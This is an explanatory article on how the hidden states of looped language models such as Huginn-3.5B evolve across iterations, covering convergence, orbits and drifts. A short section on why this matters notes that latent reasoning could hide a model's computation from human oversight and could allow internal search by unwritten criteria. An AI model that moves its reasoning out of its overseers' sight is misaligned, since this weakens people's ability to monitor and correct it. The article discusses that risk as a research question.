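# What the hidden states of recurrent-depth language models do as they iterate

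## What is a recurrent-depth language model, and what would count as reasoning inside it?

A recurrent-depth language model, also called a looped language model, is a transformer that applies the same group of layers repeatedly before predicting each token. Most language models have a fixed stack of layers and spend the same amount of computation on every prediction. A looped model can vary its computation by running the repeated layers, for example, four or sixty-four times with the same parameters. The main example here is Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch and released publicly. Their paper, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describes the loop as reasoning in latent space, meaning in the model's internal numbers rather than in words. Whether that description fits depends on how those numbers change from one iteration to the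 next and on what counts as reasoning.

### Layers, hidden states and written reasoning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a transformer, each position in the text has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that starts as a representation of the token there. Each layer updates this vector by first using attention to bring in information from the hidden states at earlier positions, then using a small feedforward network to transform each position's vector separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary.

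The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another within a single prediction. Written chain of thought gets around this limit by using the text as working memory. *Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests Huginn on problems like (9 + 8) * 2. A model using written chain of thought on this problem may first write that 9 + 8 is 17. The 17 then becomes part of the input when the layers run again. This allows more computation and leaves a record that people can read.

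Geiping and colleagues consider reasoning in words wasteful, because the model must reduce each intermediate thought to a single token before it can start the next. They instead have the model do more computation for each token. The idea has a long history, and Universal Transformers applied it to language in the late 2010s. Huginn's designers say their model was the first to test it on language with billions of parameters and hundreds of billions of tokens.

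### How Huginn computes a prediction

Huginn has three parts. The prelude P is a pair of layers that embeds the input. The recurrent block R is a group of four layers, which Lu and colleagues label R1 to R4. The coda C is another pair of layers and ends in the output matrix. For an input text x and a chosen number of iterations r, the computation runs as follows:

- e = P(x). The prelude runs once and turns the text into an embedded input e.
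- s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I). The starting state is random noise, with no information about the text.
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r. The block takes the embedded input and the previous state and produces the next state.
- p = C(sᵣ). The coda runs once on the last state and yields the next-token probabilities p.

(The first version of the paper prints R in place of C in the last line; Geiping and colleagues corrected this in the version for the NeurIPS conference.)

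At each position the state is a vector of 5,280 numbers. The sequence s₁, s₂, …, sᵣ at one position is that token's latent trajectory. Attention operates inside the block, so the trajectory at one position also depends on the states at earlier positions. For each new token, the model normally draws a fresh random state, and the earlier computation remains available only through attention.

Feeding e back in at every iteration is called input injection. Huginn joins the state and the embedded input into one vector of double width, and a learned matrix, the adapter, maps it back to 5,280 numbers before the four layers run. Geiping and colleagues explain the design by analogy with gradient descent, which improves an estimate by repeated small corrections. Each correction depends on the current estimate and on the data, so the data must be available at every step. If the text entered only through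 the starting state, the result would depend on that state. They argue that with injection and a random start, the loop should tend towards the same behaviour from any starting state, a property called path independence.

The block normalises its output at the end of each iteration, which keeps the state from growing without limit. It also receives no iteration number, so Huginn applies the same function at iteration 3 and iteration 30, and any difference in what the two iterations do must come from the state. Geiping and colleagues tried a version with an iteration number and found that it interfered with path independence and produced models that could not run usefully beyond their training depth.

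The model has eight distinct layers: two in the prelude, four in the recurrent block and two in the coda. When the block runs 32 times (r = 32), the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Of the model's 3.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion are in the recurrent block, 1.5 billion in the prelude and coda, and 0.5 billion in the token embedding. Because the block runs so many times, pretraining took nearly as much computation as it would for a standard 32-billion-parameter model. The training data was about 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics.

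### What the training asks for

During training, the number of iterations varied at random. The sampler drew τ from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, then drew r from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ and added one. The average was about 32, with most draws below it and a long tail well above. The only objective was next-token prediction, scored after the last iteration, so the model had to predict well after whatever number of iterations was drawn.

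To save memory, Geiping and colleagues send gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, back through only the last eight iterations. In a run of 32, the first 24 iterations affect the loss through the state they produce, but no gradient flows back through them. Every iteration uses the same weights, so the early ones improve along with the late ones. But training doesn't directly reward storing a partial result early and using it more than eight iterations later. I think this makes long chains of latent steps less likely, though it doesn't rule out short ones.

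No term in Huginn's training objective explicitly pushes the state to settle. Deep equilibrium models, an earlier family of looped networks, are trained to move the state towards a fixed point, which is a state that the block maps to itself. Huginn's training favours convergence only indirectly and does not require it. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, point out that random starts and random depths encourage a model to reach the same token from any starting point, given enough iterations. The conference version of the Huginn paper adds that truncating the gradients can approximate an objective based on a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues also report circling and drifting paths, which the objective does not explicitly encourage either.

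### Two failed runs

Huginn was the third attempt at full-scale training. In small trials of up to 10 billion tokens, almost every reasonable choice of normalisation and initialisation had worked about equally well, but the first full-scale run stalled quickly. The correlation between hidden states at different positions rose to 1.0, meaning the model produced the same state for every token. Geiping and colleagues attribute the failure to an initialisation under which each pass through the block mixed information across positions and made the states more alike, an effect that compounded with repetition.

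For the second run they rescaled the embeddings, changed the placement of the normalisation and replaced a plain sum of state and input with the learned adapter. The correlation again quickly rose to nearly 1.0, but it came back down after about 150 training steps, and the loss then fell. The defect showed only when they varied the number of iterations and found that validation perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was the same after 1 iteration as after 32. The block had learned to ignore its incoming state, so each pass recomputed the answer from the embedded input, and the 31 passes after the first added nothing.

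The third run restored the original placement of the normalisation, kept the adapter and cut the peak learning rate to a tenth of its first value. It soon overtook the second run, and its predictions improved with more iterations. Several settings changed between runs, so the comparison does not show which of them mattered. It does show that a network can run a loop 32 times and predict text tolerably without benefiting from the repetition.

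Later attempts to add loops to existing models had similar problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports an experiment that ran the whole of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an ordinary pretrained model, three times in succession. Without input injection, the second and third passes predicted slightly worse than the first, by about 0.01 and 0.02 nats (the unit of prediction loss). Combining the input and the state through a learned projection did not help. The later passes improved on the first when the loop kept direct access to the original input through a weighted average, z = we + (1 − w)h, where e is the original embedding, h is the output of the previous pass and w is a single learned number that started at 0.97. The gain was small, about 0.02 nats with the same data and random seed.

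### Other looped models

Other looped models differ in how much of the network repeats and in whether the input is added again at each iteration. Ouro is a family of models trained from scratch without a prelude or coda, so the entire stack of layers repeats. *Parcae* (2026) introduced a model of the same name that constrains its injection parameters to keep the hidden state from exploding. LoopUS is Qwen3-1.7B converted into a looped model, with a trained component that determines when to halt. The retrofitted Llama and OLMo models also began as ordinary pretrained networks, whose middle layers became the recurrent block. The table combines descriptions from Olszowiec and colleagues and from *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026).

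| Model | Layers looped | Iterations in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 4 | random, mean 32 | yes |
| Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B | 24 and 48 | 4, fixed | no |
| Parcae, 140M to 1.3B | 2 to 8, by size | random, mean 8 | yes |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 25 | up to 20, with learned halting | no |
| Retrofitted Llama-3.2-1B | 6 | 32 | yes |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2-1B | 6 | 16 or 32, by checkpoint | yes |

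The last column matters most for interpreting a trajectory. In Ouro and LoopUS, the prompt enters once and is then stored only in the state, so a pass that damages the state also damages the information about the prompt. Huginn can recover the prompt from e at any iteration. The models also differ in size, training data and tokenizer, so a difference between two rows rarely has a single explanation.

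### Three hypotheses about what the loop does

Suppose Huginn correctly answers (9 + 8) * 2 without writing out any steps. At least three kinds of process could have produced the answer, 34, and we would expect the hidden state to follow a different path under each.

The first is latent chain of thought, in which the model computes intermediate results one after another in its hidden states and uses each to obtain the next. If it does this, 17 should appear before 34. Lu and colleagues test this by sorting the vocabulary by score at each iteration and recording the ranks of the intermediate and final results. If the model reasons in steps, the intermediate result should rise towards the top first, and the final result should follow after a delay. That order alone would not prove that the model reasons in steps, since 17 might appear without influencing the answer. It would be stronger evidence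 if altering the 17 inside the state changed the answer to match.

A looped transformer can work this way if it is trained to. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) added a loop to a small Qwen model and supervised the intermediate steps of a task. The model learned to carry out one step per iteration, and kept doing so when later training graded only final answers. Its accuracy held at 70 per cent through 18 steps, about one and a half times its training depth. Huginn never received this kind of supervision, so the result doesn't show whether Huginn learned to work the same way.

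Under the second hypothesis, iterative refinement, the loop repeatedly improves a single estimate. The score of 34 should rise gradually, perhaps from a vague preference for numbers, and 17 should never have the highest score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a loop of this kind in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*. Simply reapplying a block of layers in a frozen model usually made the model worse. They instead treated the block's update as one coarse step along a continuous path and replaced it with several smaller, damped steps towards the same destination. This raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.64 percentage points. Better answers from a loop are therefore not enough to show that it works through a problem in stages.

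The third hypothesis is search, in which the model holds several candidate answers or approaches, compares them and keeps the best. Geiping and colleagues hope for something like this when they write of "deep exploration of multiple directions simultaneously". In the example, the state might hold both 34 and 25, the result of ignoring the brackets, until a comparison eliminates 25. Evidence for search would have to include something in the state that evaluates the candidates and determines which one is kept. Two high-ranking tokens would not be enough, because a model that is merely unsure also spreads its scores over several answers. Simple arithmetic is also a poor place to look for search, because a direct procedure exists.

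More than one of these hypotheses may be true. Huginn might also compute 17 and use it within a single pass, since each iteration contains four layers and the prelude adds two more before the loop starts. Measurements taken once per iteration would then show only the refinement of 34, even though the model had computed 17 first.

Testing any of this requires a way to read hidden states as words. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to a hidden state, as though no layers remained. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's coda. At the end of an iteration, this gives approximately the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there. Both lenses can miss information that the state holds in some other form, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

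### Why the distinction matters

Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce networks that search internally, generating possible plans and choosing among them by a criterion that nobody wrote down. Search needs an operation that can repeat, and an ordinary transformer can repeat one at most as many times as it has layers. A recurrent block removes that limit, but it can repeat an operation without searching. Gradient descent, the analogy behind Huginn's design, repeatedly updates a single estimate without comparing alternatives, and in Huginn's second training run the repetition accomplished nothing.

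Whichever hypothesis is right, oversight is a more immediate concern. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving computation from written reasoning into latent space takes away people's control over a model's "thoughts" and their ability to interpret them, and they call for more research before anyone deploys such systems at scale. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the concern but think the difference is smaller than it looks. They argue that ordinary transformers already compute a great deal in their intermediate layers, that written chains of thought are becoming harder to interpret, and that techniques for analysing intermediate layers also apply to a loop.

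## Do the hidden states settle as the loop repeats?

Even a loop that updates a single number can settle or diverge. For example, the rule x′ = 0.5x + 1 computes the next value x′ from the current value x. Starting from 0, it produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. At 2 the rule returns 2, so 2 is its fixed point. Each step halves the distance to 2 from any starting value, so starting from 10 produces 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on.

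A state made of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a rule can rotate it as well as shrink it. A rule that rotates the point by 90 degrees around the origin and halves its distance from the origin sends (1, 0) to (0, 0.5), then to (−0.25, 0), and so on along an inward spiral. Without the halving, the point moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0), and repeats this orbit. The one-number rule x′ = x + 1 has no fixed point, and the state drifts from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and so on.

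All four rules have the form x′ = Ax + b, where A is a number or a matrix. They differ mainly in the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. The eigenvalues are the factors by which A stretches vectors in certain directions, and they are complex numbers if A rotates. Subtracting one trajectory from another cancels b, so only A acts on the gap between them, and in the long run the spectral radius sets how fast that gap closes or widens. The halving rule and the spiral both have a spectral radius of 0.5, and any value below 1 guarantees convergence to one fixed point from every start. The pure rotation and x + 1 both have a spectral radius of exactly 1, so the gap need not close, and the result can be an orbit or a drift.

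A transformer block is not linear, but close to a fixed point it behaves approximately like a linear rule whose matrix is the block's Jacobian, which records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) use this approximation to explain why some of their looped models oscillate instead of settling. Their remedy is damping, which moves the state only a fraction η of the way to the block's output. With η = 0.5, the pure rotation's eigenvalues change from ±i to 0.5 ± 0.5i, whose absolute value is about 0.71, so the orbit spirals inward to the same fixed point. Damping does not make the drifting rule settle, because x + 1 becomes x + 0.5, which still drifts, at half the speed.

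The same paper stresses that a bounded state need not converge. The pure rotation, for example, keeps moving around its circle. Huginn's state could therefore still circle, even though normalisation at the end of each iteration stops it from growing endlessly.

### Movement inside a settled loop

A block can return its input unchanged even though the layers inside it keep changing the state. Suppose a block has two layers, the first computing x/2 + 1 and the second x/2. One full pass gives x/4 + 1/2, which has a fixed point at 2/3. Starting from 2/3, the first layer gives 4/3 and the second gives 2/3 again. The state therefore looks constant when recorded once per iteration, but keeps alternating between 4/3 and 2/3 when recorded after each layer.

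Blayney and colleagues prove the general case. If applying layers B₁ to Bₖ in order returns the state X to itself, then applying B₁ to both sides shows that Y = B₁(X) returns to itself under the order B₂, …, Bₖ, B₁. Y is therefore a fixed point of the loop when the loop is taken to start after the first layer. Repeating the argument gives every layer its own fixed point. Once the loop has converged, the state moves through the same closed circuit on every pass, with one point per layer (four in Huginn). They call this a cyclic fixed point. In a two-dimensional projection of retrofitted Llama's states, later passes trace the same circuit. For convergence, an orbit means that the state after the same layer keeps moving from one iteration to the next, so this circuit is not an orbit.

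Once the states stop changing between iterations, attention has to stop changing too. For one layer, the bound that Blayney and colleagues derive is

‖S(Xₜ) − S(Xₜ₋₁)‖ ≤ L · (2Bκ/√d) · ‖Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁‖.

Here Xₜ is the input to the layer's attention at iteration t, and S(Xₜ) is the attention pattern, the weights each position gives to earlier ones. B is an upper limit on the size of the inputs, κ is the size of the product of the layer's query and key matrices, and d is the width of those matrices. L is the maximum factor by which softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, can magnify a difference; a recent result gives it as 1/2. The factor 2 is there because the state enters the scores twice, once as query and once as key. Since the layer's parameters are the same at every iteration, only the last term, the change in the state, can vary. If that change shrinks tenfold, so does the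 upper limit on the change in attention.

The bound doesn't hold in reverse, so similar attention patterns don't show that the states have settled. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's attention patterns stayed closely similar from loop to loop over eight iterations, although its states reached no fixed point.

### Which models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 iterations on 256 random examples from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with the written solutions included. At every layer and iteration, they measured how far the hidden state was from that layer's state at iteration 128, which they used as a proxy for the fixed point. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae-770M, but the states in Ouro-1.4B kept drifting.

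This measure reaches zero at iteration 128 whether or not the states settle, so the evidence for settling is how early the curve flattens. A curve for the whole set can also hide exceptions, and the states of a small share of Huginn's tokens circle or drift.

The distance between Ouro's successive states also shrank to a low level, although the states did not converge. Shrinking steps don't guarantee convergence. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, all in the same direction, shrink towards zero but add up to an infinite distance. A similar slow drift would fit both of Ouro's curves.

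Olszowiec and colleagues looked at shorter runs and at individual tokens. They counted a token as settled if its steps in the last third of the run were, on average, less than a quarter as long as those in the first third. The table gives the range over three sets of prompts: competition mathematics, simple arithmetic, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The "Thinking" models are versions of Ouro with extra training for written reasoning.

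| Model | Input injection | Iterations run | Steps compared at each end | Tokens settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | yes | 16 | 5 | 98–99% |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2-1B | yes | 16 | 5 | 100% |
| Parcae-1.3B | yes | 8 | 2 | 100% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | no | 20 | 6 | 100% |
| Ouro-2.6B | no | 6 | 1 | 93–96% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | no | 6 | 1 | 86–92% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | no | 6 | 1 | 40–62% |
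| Ouro-1.4B | no | 6 | 1 | 10–19% |

The exact cut-off of a quarter matters little for most rows. The late steps were only 3 to 15 per cent as long as the early ones in six of the eight models, and about half as long in Ouro-1.4B. Only Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, at 28 to 30 per cent, is close to the cut-off.

The number of iterations matters more. If each step of a loop is 0.84 times as long as the one before, the loop converges. But over six iterations its last step is still half as long as its first, so the criterion counts it as unsettled, just like Ouro-1.4B. Over 16 iterations the ratio falls to about 0.18, and the same loop passes. So the low figure for Ouro-1.4B does not show by itself that the model fails to converge. The main evidence for that is the 128-iteration run, but that run took Ouro to 32 times its training depth.

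During generation, a model stores vectors called keys and values for each earlier token, and attention reads from them. A looped model ordinarily keeps a separate set for each iteration. If the earlier tokens' hidden states have settled, the set from the last iteration should work for every iteration. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which this substitution barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse at four iterations, the number Ouro trained with. This suggests that Ouro's states differ in ways that matter from one iteration to the next, even within its training range.

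Huang and colleagues use a stricter definition of convergence for individual tokens in Huginn than a comparison of early and late steps. They count a token as converged once every remaining step is shorter than 2 per cent of the state's length. Tokens meet this condition at different iterations. The definition can also miss steady drift, since a state that moved by 1 per cent of its length in the same direction at every iteration would count as converged but still travel a long way over a hundred iterations.

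### What makes a loop settle

The table suggests that input injection makes the hidden states settle, but the models differ in too many other ways for the table to prove it. Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of architecture by testing untrained 12-layer models with random weights. They used the normalisation layouts of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without input injection, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Every layout was unstable without injection, but most reached a stable fixed point when it was added. Ouro's layout remained unstable even with injection, and the researchers don't explain why.

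In one of the unstable cases, the retrofitted models' layout without injection, the state grew without limit, but its direction hardly changed from one iteration to the next. A measure of angle would count this as convergence. The direction hardly changed because each new contribution from the block was tiny compared with the accumulated state. Similarly, under the rule x′ = x + 1, the step from 1,000 to 1,001 is as large as the step from 0 to 1 but is much smaller relative to the resulting value.

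To explain the role of injection, Blayney and colleagues write one iteration as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Be + R(xₜ, e),

an equation they take over from Parcae's designers. A carries the old state forward, B brings in the embedded input e, and R stands for everything nonlinear that the attention and feedforward layers add. In a model without injection, the old state passes through unchanged and the layers add to it, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. That puts the linear part on the edge between settling and drifting. With injection through a learned matrix, such as Huginn's adapter, A is the half of that matrix that acts on the state. If its entries start as independent random numbers with a standard deviation below 1/√D, where D is the length of the state vector, the spectral radius of A is below 1 with near certainty when D is large. Common initialisation schemes meet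 this condition, so a loop with injection starts out with a linear part that forgets its past.

Training does not seem to undo this. In the trained retrofitted models, the spectral radius of A is 0.48 (Llama), 0.45 (TinyLlama) and 0.52 (OLMo-2). But these figures describe only the linear part of the update, and R also depends on the state. If the linear part multiplies the state by 0.5 and the layers add another 0.8 times the state, the total factor is 1.3 and the loop diverges, even though A alone would shrink the state.

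For Huginn the same calculation gives 0.24, but the analysis does not strictly apply. The equation assumes that the state passes from one iteration to the next by addition alone. Parcae and the retrofitted models fit this assumption because their layers normalise a copy of the state, process it and add the result to the untouched original. Huginn also normalises the sum, twice in each layer. Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the input's length leaves the output unchanged, which the rule Ax + b cannot reproduce. So 0.24 is not the fraction of the distance to the fixed point that remains after each iteration. Calculating that would require the Jacobian of the entire block, including normalisation. Huginn's convergence is a solid observation, but this theory only partly explains it, and Blayney and colleagues say they have limited theoretical understanding of when and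 why looped models are stable.

Their most direct evidence on the spectral radius comes from training models with different values of it. They took the 140-million-parameter version of Parcae, whose A is a learned matrix with a spectral radius held below 1, and replaced that matrix with a single fixed number ρ. They trained separate models with ρ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, using an average of 8 iterations and a maximum of 16, then tested them with up to 128 iterations. At 1.0, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran beyond its training depths. In the models with ρ below 1, both the size of the state and the perplexity stayed steady. Since the training recipe was otherwise almost the same, the spectral radius very probably caused the difference, at least in this small model.

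Experiments with trained language models also suggest that injection helps the state converge. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) trained 60-million-parameter models that iterate until the state stops changing or they reach a step limit. When the loop received the input only through its starting state, 12.4 per cent of tokens converged within the limit, compared with 99.7 per cent when the input was added again at every step. Concatenating the input with the state instead of adding it, which is closer to Huginn's method, gave 88.6 per cent.

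Still, injection can't be necessary, because LoopUS settles without it. Olszowiec and colleagues note that its loop contains a gate that smooths changes to the state, which probably acts like damping. Ouro-2.6B has neither injection nor such a gate and still meets their criterion for most tokens. Its designers duplicated the 24 layers of Ouro-1.4B and trained the result further, so each iteration applies twice as many layers. Nobody has separated the effect of the model's size from that of the longer block.

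Injection isn't sufficient either, because the training method also matters. Huang and colleagues trained models with Huginn's general layout, including injection, at a fixed depth of five iterations. When gradients ran back through all five during training, running the model for 64 iterations raised its perplexity by more than 25 per cent, and reading only the last iteration's keys and values raised it by 21 per cent. When gradients ran back through only the last two, the corresponding increases were at most 2 and 3 per cent.

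Huginn's own training truncates gradients too, which now looks like one of the reasons it settles. Plausibly, full gradients let each of the five iterations learn a separate step in a fixed sequence, with the fifth producing the answer, whereas truncated gradients only favor a block that improves whatever state it receives. Training Huginn at randomly drawn depths also favors such a block.

### The shape of the path

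Two loops can settle equally fast along different paths, one straight and one spiralling. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured these paths in a small GPT-2-type model with 12 layers and a state of 768 numbers. Unlike Huginn, the model has three loops, which repeat layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. For each loop, they recorded the length of every step and the cosine of the angle between successive steps, which is 1 when the steps point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

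In all three loops, the steps shrank quickly, typically within 5 to 10 iterations. The cosine settled at moderate values, which fell during training to about 0.5 to 0.65 in the later checkpoints. Projected onto a plane, the states formed tight arcs inside each loop and made larger jumps from one loop to the next. Pappone and colleagues call this a two-scale picture, with small refinements inside a loop and a slower, larger drift across the depth of the network. Huginn has only one loop, so only the findings about movement within a loop might carry over to it.

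They describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal, which is accurate as a trend over training, but the steps are not at right angles. A cosine of 0.5 to 0.65 means a turn of about 50 to 60 degrees, so each step keeps a good deal of the previous step's direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. On a plane, steps that turn this much while shrinking trace an inward spiral like the one in the toy system, but in 768 dimensions the same numbers fit many other paths.

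Pappone and colleagues also propose a stopping rule based on this geometry. They argue that step length can level off at a small value while the direction keeps turning, so a model should stop when the difference between two successive steps becomes small. In their tests, this rule preserved prediction quality at loose thresholds where a rule based on step length did not. The spiral probably doesn't explain this advantage, though. When two equally long steps are 60 degrees apart, the difference between them is as long as either step, because the three lengths form an equilateral triangle. If the steps stopped shrinking, the difference would stop shrinking too. Part of the advantage may come from requiring two small readings in a row.

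The evidence comes from one small model trained on 300 million tokens, and the measurements are averages over tokens, as the paper acknowledges. These averages could mix tokens whose hidden states move straight toward a fixed point with tokens whose hidden states circle it.

### Models that train for equilibrium

Two designs from 2026 make settling part of the model's definition. One is the Attractor Model, which Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad say was motivated by the convergence that Blayney and colleagues found. An ordinary transformer first produces an initial output vector for each position. A second, usually smaller network then updates that vector repeatedly, receiving the original version again at every step, until the relative change falls below a tolerance. The model makes its prediction from the resulting equilibrium, and training doesn't require storing the intermediate states.

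Attractor Models do reach equilibrium faster than Parcae. In a projection over 16 iterations, an Attractor Model's states collapsed onto one point by about the eighth, while Parcae's were still drifting slightly. (Parcae counts as quickly convergent in the 128-iteration runs, so whether a model appears to have settled depends partly on how closely one looks.) But the first network also learned during training to place its proposal close to the equilibrium, which left the loop little to do. The designers did not plan this effect, which Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call equilibrium internalisation. Quality peaked after a single iteration at every size tested, and skipping the loop barely reduced it. Without any iterations, the 140-million-parameter model matched or beat a Parcae model of the same size running eight. The loop improved the network during training but did little afterwards, so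 fast convergence is a poor sign of how much a loop computes.

Movahedi and colleagues use convergence to decide when their model, FPRM, should stop. It repeats its block until the relative change in its hidden state drops below a tolerance, and damps the steps if progress stalls. They tested it on tasks that require composing a series of permutations in order. After training on sequences of 32, it reached about 98 per cent accuracy or better on sequences of 128. It ran more iterations for longer sequences, so a loop that converges can still adjust its amount of computation to the problem.

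FPRM has 7 million parameters, and its designers tested it on puzzles and algorithmic tasks, not on language. They also warn that too much contraction limits what a network can express. In the toy system, for example, a factor of 0.5 shrinks any difference between two states to less than a thousandth of its original size in ten steps, so the state loses any information that the input does not keep supplying. They report that FPRM scored 94.2 per cent on the hardest Sudoku set. The Attractor Model's published score is 91.4 per cent, but FPRM's designers got only 71.4 per cent when they tried to reproduce it, so comparisons between the two designs should wait for independent runs.

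### Convergence and the three hypotheses

All of the hypotheses about Huginn's loop are compatible with a state that settles. For example, suppose a state has two slots, a and b, and each iteration of the block applies a′ = 9 + 8 and b′ = 2a. Starting from (0, 0), the state becomes (17, 0), then (17, 34), and stays there. This is a latent chain of thought, because the second iteration uses the result of the first. It also converges exactly, because the rule's spectral radius is 0.

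A single slot with the rule b′ = 0.5b + 17 starts at 0, goes to 17, 25.5 and 29.75, and approaches 34. This is iterative refinement of one estimate. The 17 appears because it is halfway to the answer, not because the loop has computed 9 + 8. A search that compares candidates and keeps the best would also settle once it had chosen.

Hidden states can settle even when repeating the loop does nothing. In Huginn's second, failed training run, the block's output did not depend on its incoming state, so it would have reached its fixed point after one iteration and stayed there. A failure to settle is not evidence of reasoning either, because Ouro-1.4B's drift at iteration 100 could as easily come from running the model for far more iterations than it was trained on. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stability helps with reasoning tasks or restricts what a model can do.

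The share of tokens that settle depends little on problem difficulty. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in every model it differed by less than 3 percentage points between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition problems. Huginn's top-ranked token often changed before the state settled, on average 1.4 to 1.7 times per generated token within 16 iterations, more than in any other model they tested. We can't tell from the length of the steps whether a model is working out intermediate results during those changes or correcting a poor first guess.

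## What are the orbits and drifts, and how common are they?

Huginn's hidden states have 5,280 dimensions, so plotting their paths requires reducing them to fewer dimensions. Geiping and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. They applied PCA to every state of every token in a whole sequence. They then plotted the paths of individual tokens along the first six directions, two at a time, giving three plots per token.

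Since all tokens share one set of directions, the leading directions mostly show how tokens differ. Along the first two, the tokens of the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message) form a separate group. The swirls that made the pictures well known appear when you zoom in.

Many of the selected tokens converge. In a question about Goethe's *Faust*, the pieces of the name "Goethe" go to fixed points without circling. The main example of an orbit is the token "3" in a GSM8K problem in which Claire makes a 3-egg omelette every morning. The token's state circles in all three pictures. The example of a drift, which the paper calls a slider, is the token "wrong" in a message from someone who wants help making a bomb and feels wronged by a person at school. In the same message, the state at "school" repeatedly approaches its 128th state and moves away again.

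The paper is inconsistent about where orbits occur. The main text describes them as extending far beyond arithmetic and often appearing on words that shape the response, such as "makes" and "thinks", but an appendix caption limits them to mathematical reasoning and "thinking tokens". The paper shows only a few hand-picked sequences, not enough to tell which description is right.

Geiping and colleagues also repeated some runs from up to five random starting states, and each token's state settled into the same orbit every time. In the toy system's pure rotation, by contrast, the starting distance from the centre determines which circle the state follows. An orbit that attracts paths from different starts is called a limit cycle, and no linear rule can produce one. To produce one, the block would have to push the state outwards when it is too close to the centre and inwards when it is too far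 away.

### Two guesses about their purpose

Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits "could serve a similar purpose to periodic patterns" found in transformers trained on arithmetic, and that the model could use the drift in sliders to count how many iterations have occurred. The paper reports no experiment that tests either hypothesis by altering an orbit or a drift and checking whether the answer changes. In their summary, they make the stronger claim that the patterns suggest the model is learning to implement reasoning in new ways.

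The arithmetic comparison refers to work by Nanda and colleagues on small transformers that add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 plus 4 is 2. These networks represent each number as a fixed angle on a circle and add numbers by adding their angles. In Huginn, by contrast, the hidden state for a single "3" moves around a circle as the model iterates. For this orbit to encode the number in a similar way, some property of it, such as its speed or its position at a given iteration, would have to differ between a 3 and a 4. Geiping and colleagues don't report comparing the orbits of different numbers.

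Huginn isn't given the iteration number, so any count would have to be in its state. It's less clear how a count would help, because training depths vary at random and knowing that 20 iterations have passed wouldn't be enough to work out how many remain. An observer could also work out the iteration number from a steady drift even if the model never used it. Showing that the model uses the drift as a count would require evidence that the block responds to how far the state has drifted.

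### Counting the exceptions

To find out how common these patterns are, Blayney and colleagues wrote a program that labels each token's path. It runs 128 iterations and computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between each state and the final one. If the state converges, the similarity climbs to nearly 1 and stays there. If the state circles, the similarity rises and falls as the state passes its final position. The toy rotation by 90 degrees, for example, gives 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. If the state drifts, the similarity keeps climbing until the end.

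The program analyses the series, leaving out the last state's similarity to itself, as follows:

1. It fits a straight line to the series and subtracts it, so that a steady climb doesn't obscure an oscillation.
2. It fades out both ends of what remains and applies a Fourier transform, which splits a series into oscillations of different frequencies. It keeps the strongest one.
3. If at least 90 per cent of the original similarities are 0.95 or higher, it labels the token a fixed point.
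4. If not, and the strongest oscillation swings by at least 0.05 from trough to peak and completes at least two cycles, the label is orbit.
5. If neither applies and the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the series, the label is slider. Anything left over is unknown.

The program tests for fixed points first, so it never tests small orbits as orbits. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so a state could circle indefinitely at a radius of up to about 16 per cent of the distance from the origin to the circle's centre, and the program would still classify it as a fixed point. The Fourier step looks for a strong frequency over the whole run but doesn't check whether the swings are shrinking, so a wide spiral that closes slowly can count as an orbit. A token that converges very late can count as a slider.

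Blayney and colleagues applied the program to the whole GSM8K test set with different system prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | System prompt | Tokens without a fixed point | Orbits | Sliders | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | none | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Huginn | short, about mathematics | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
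| Huginn | long persona | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 2.81 |
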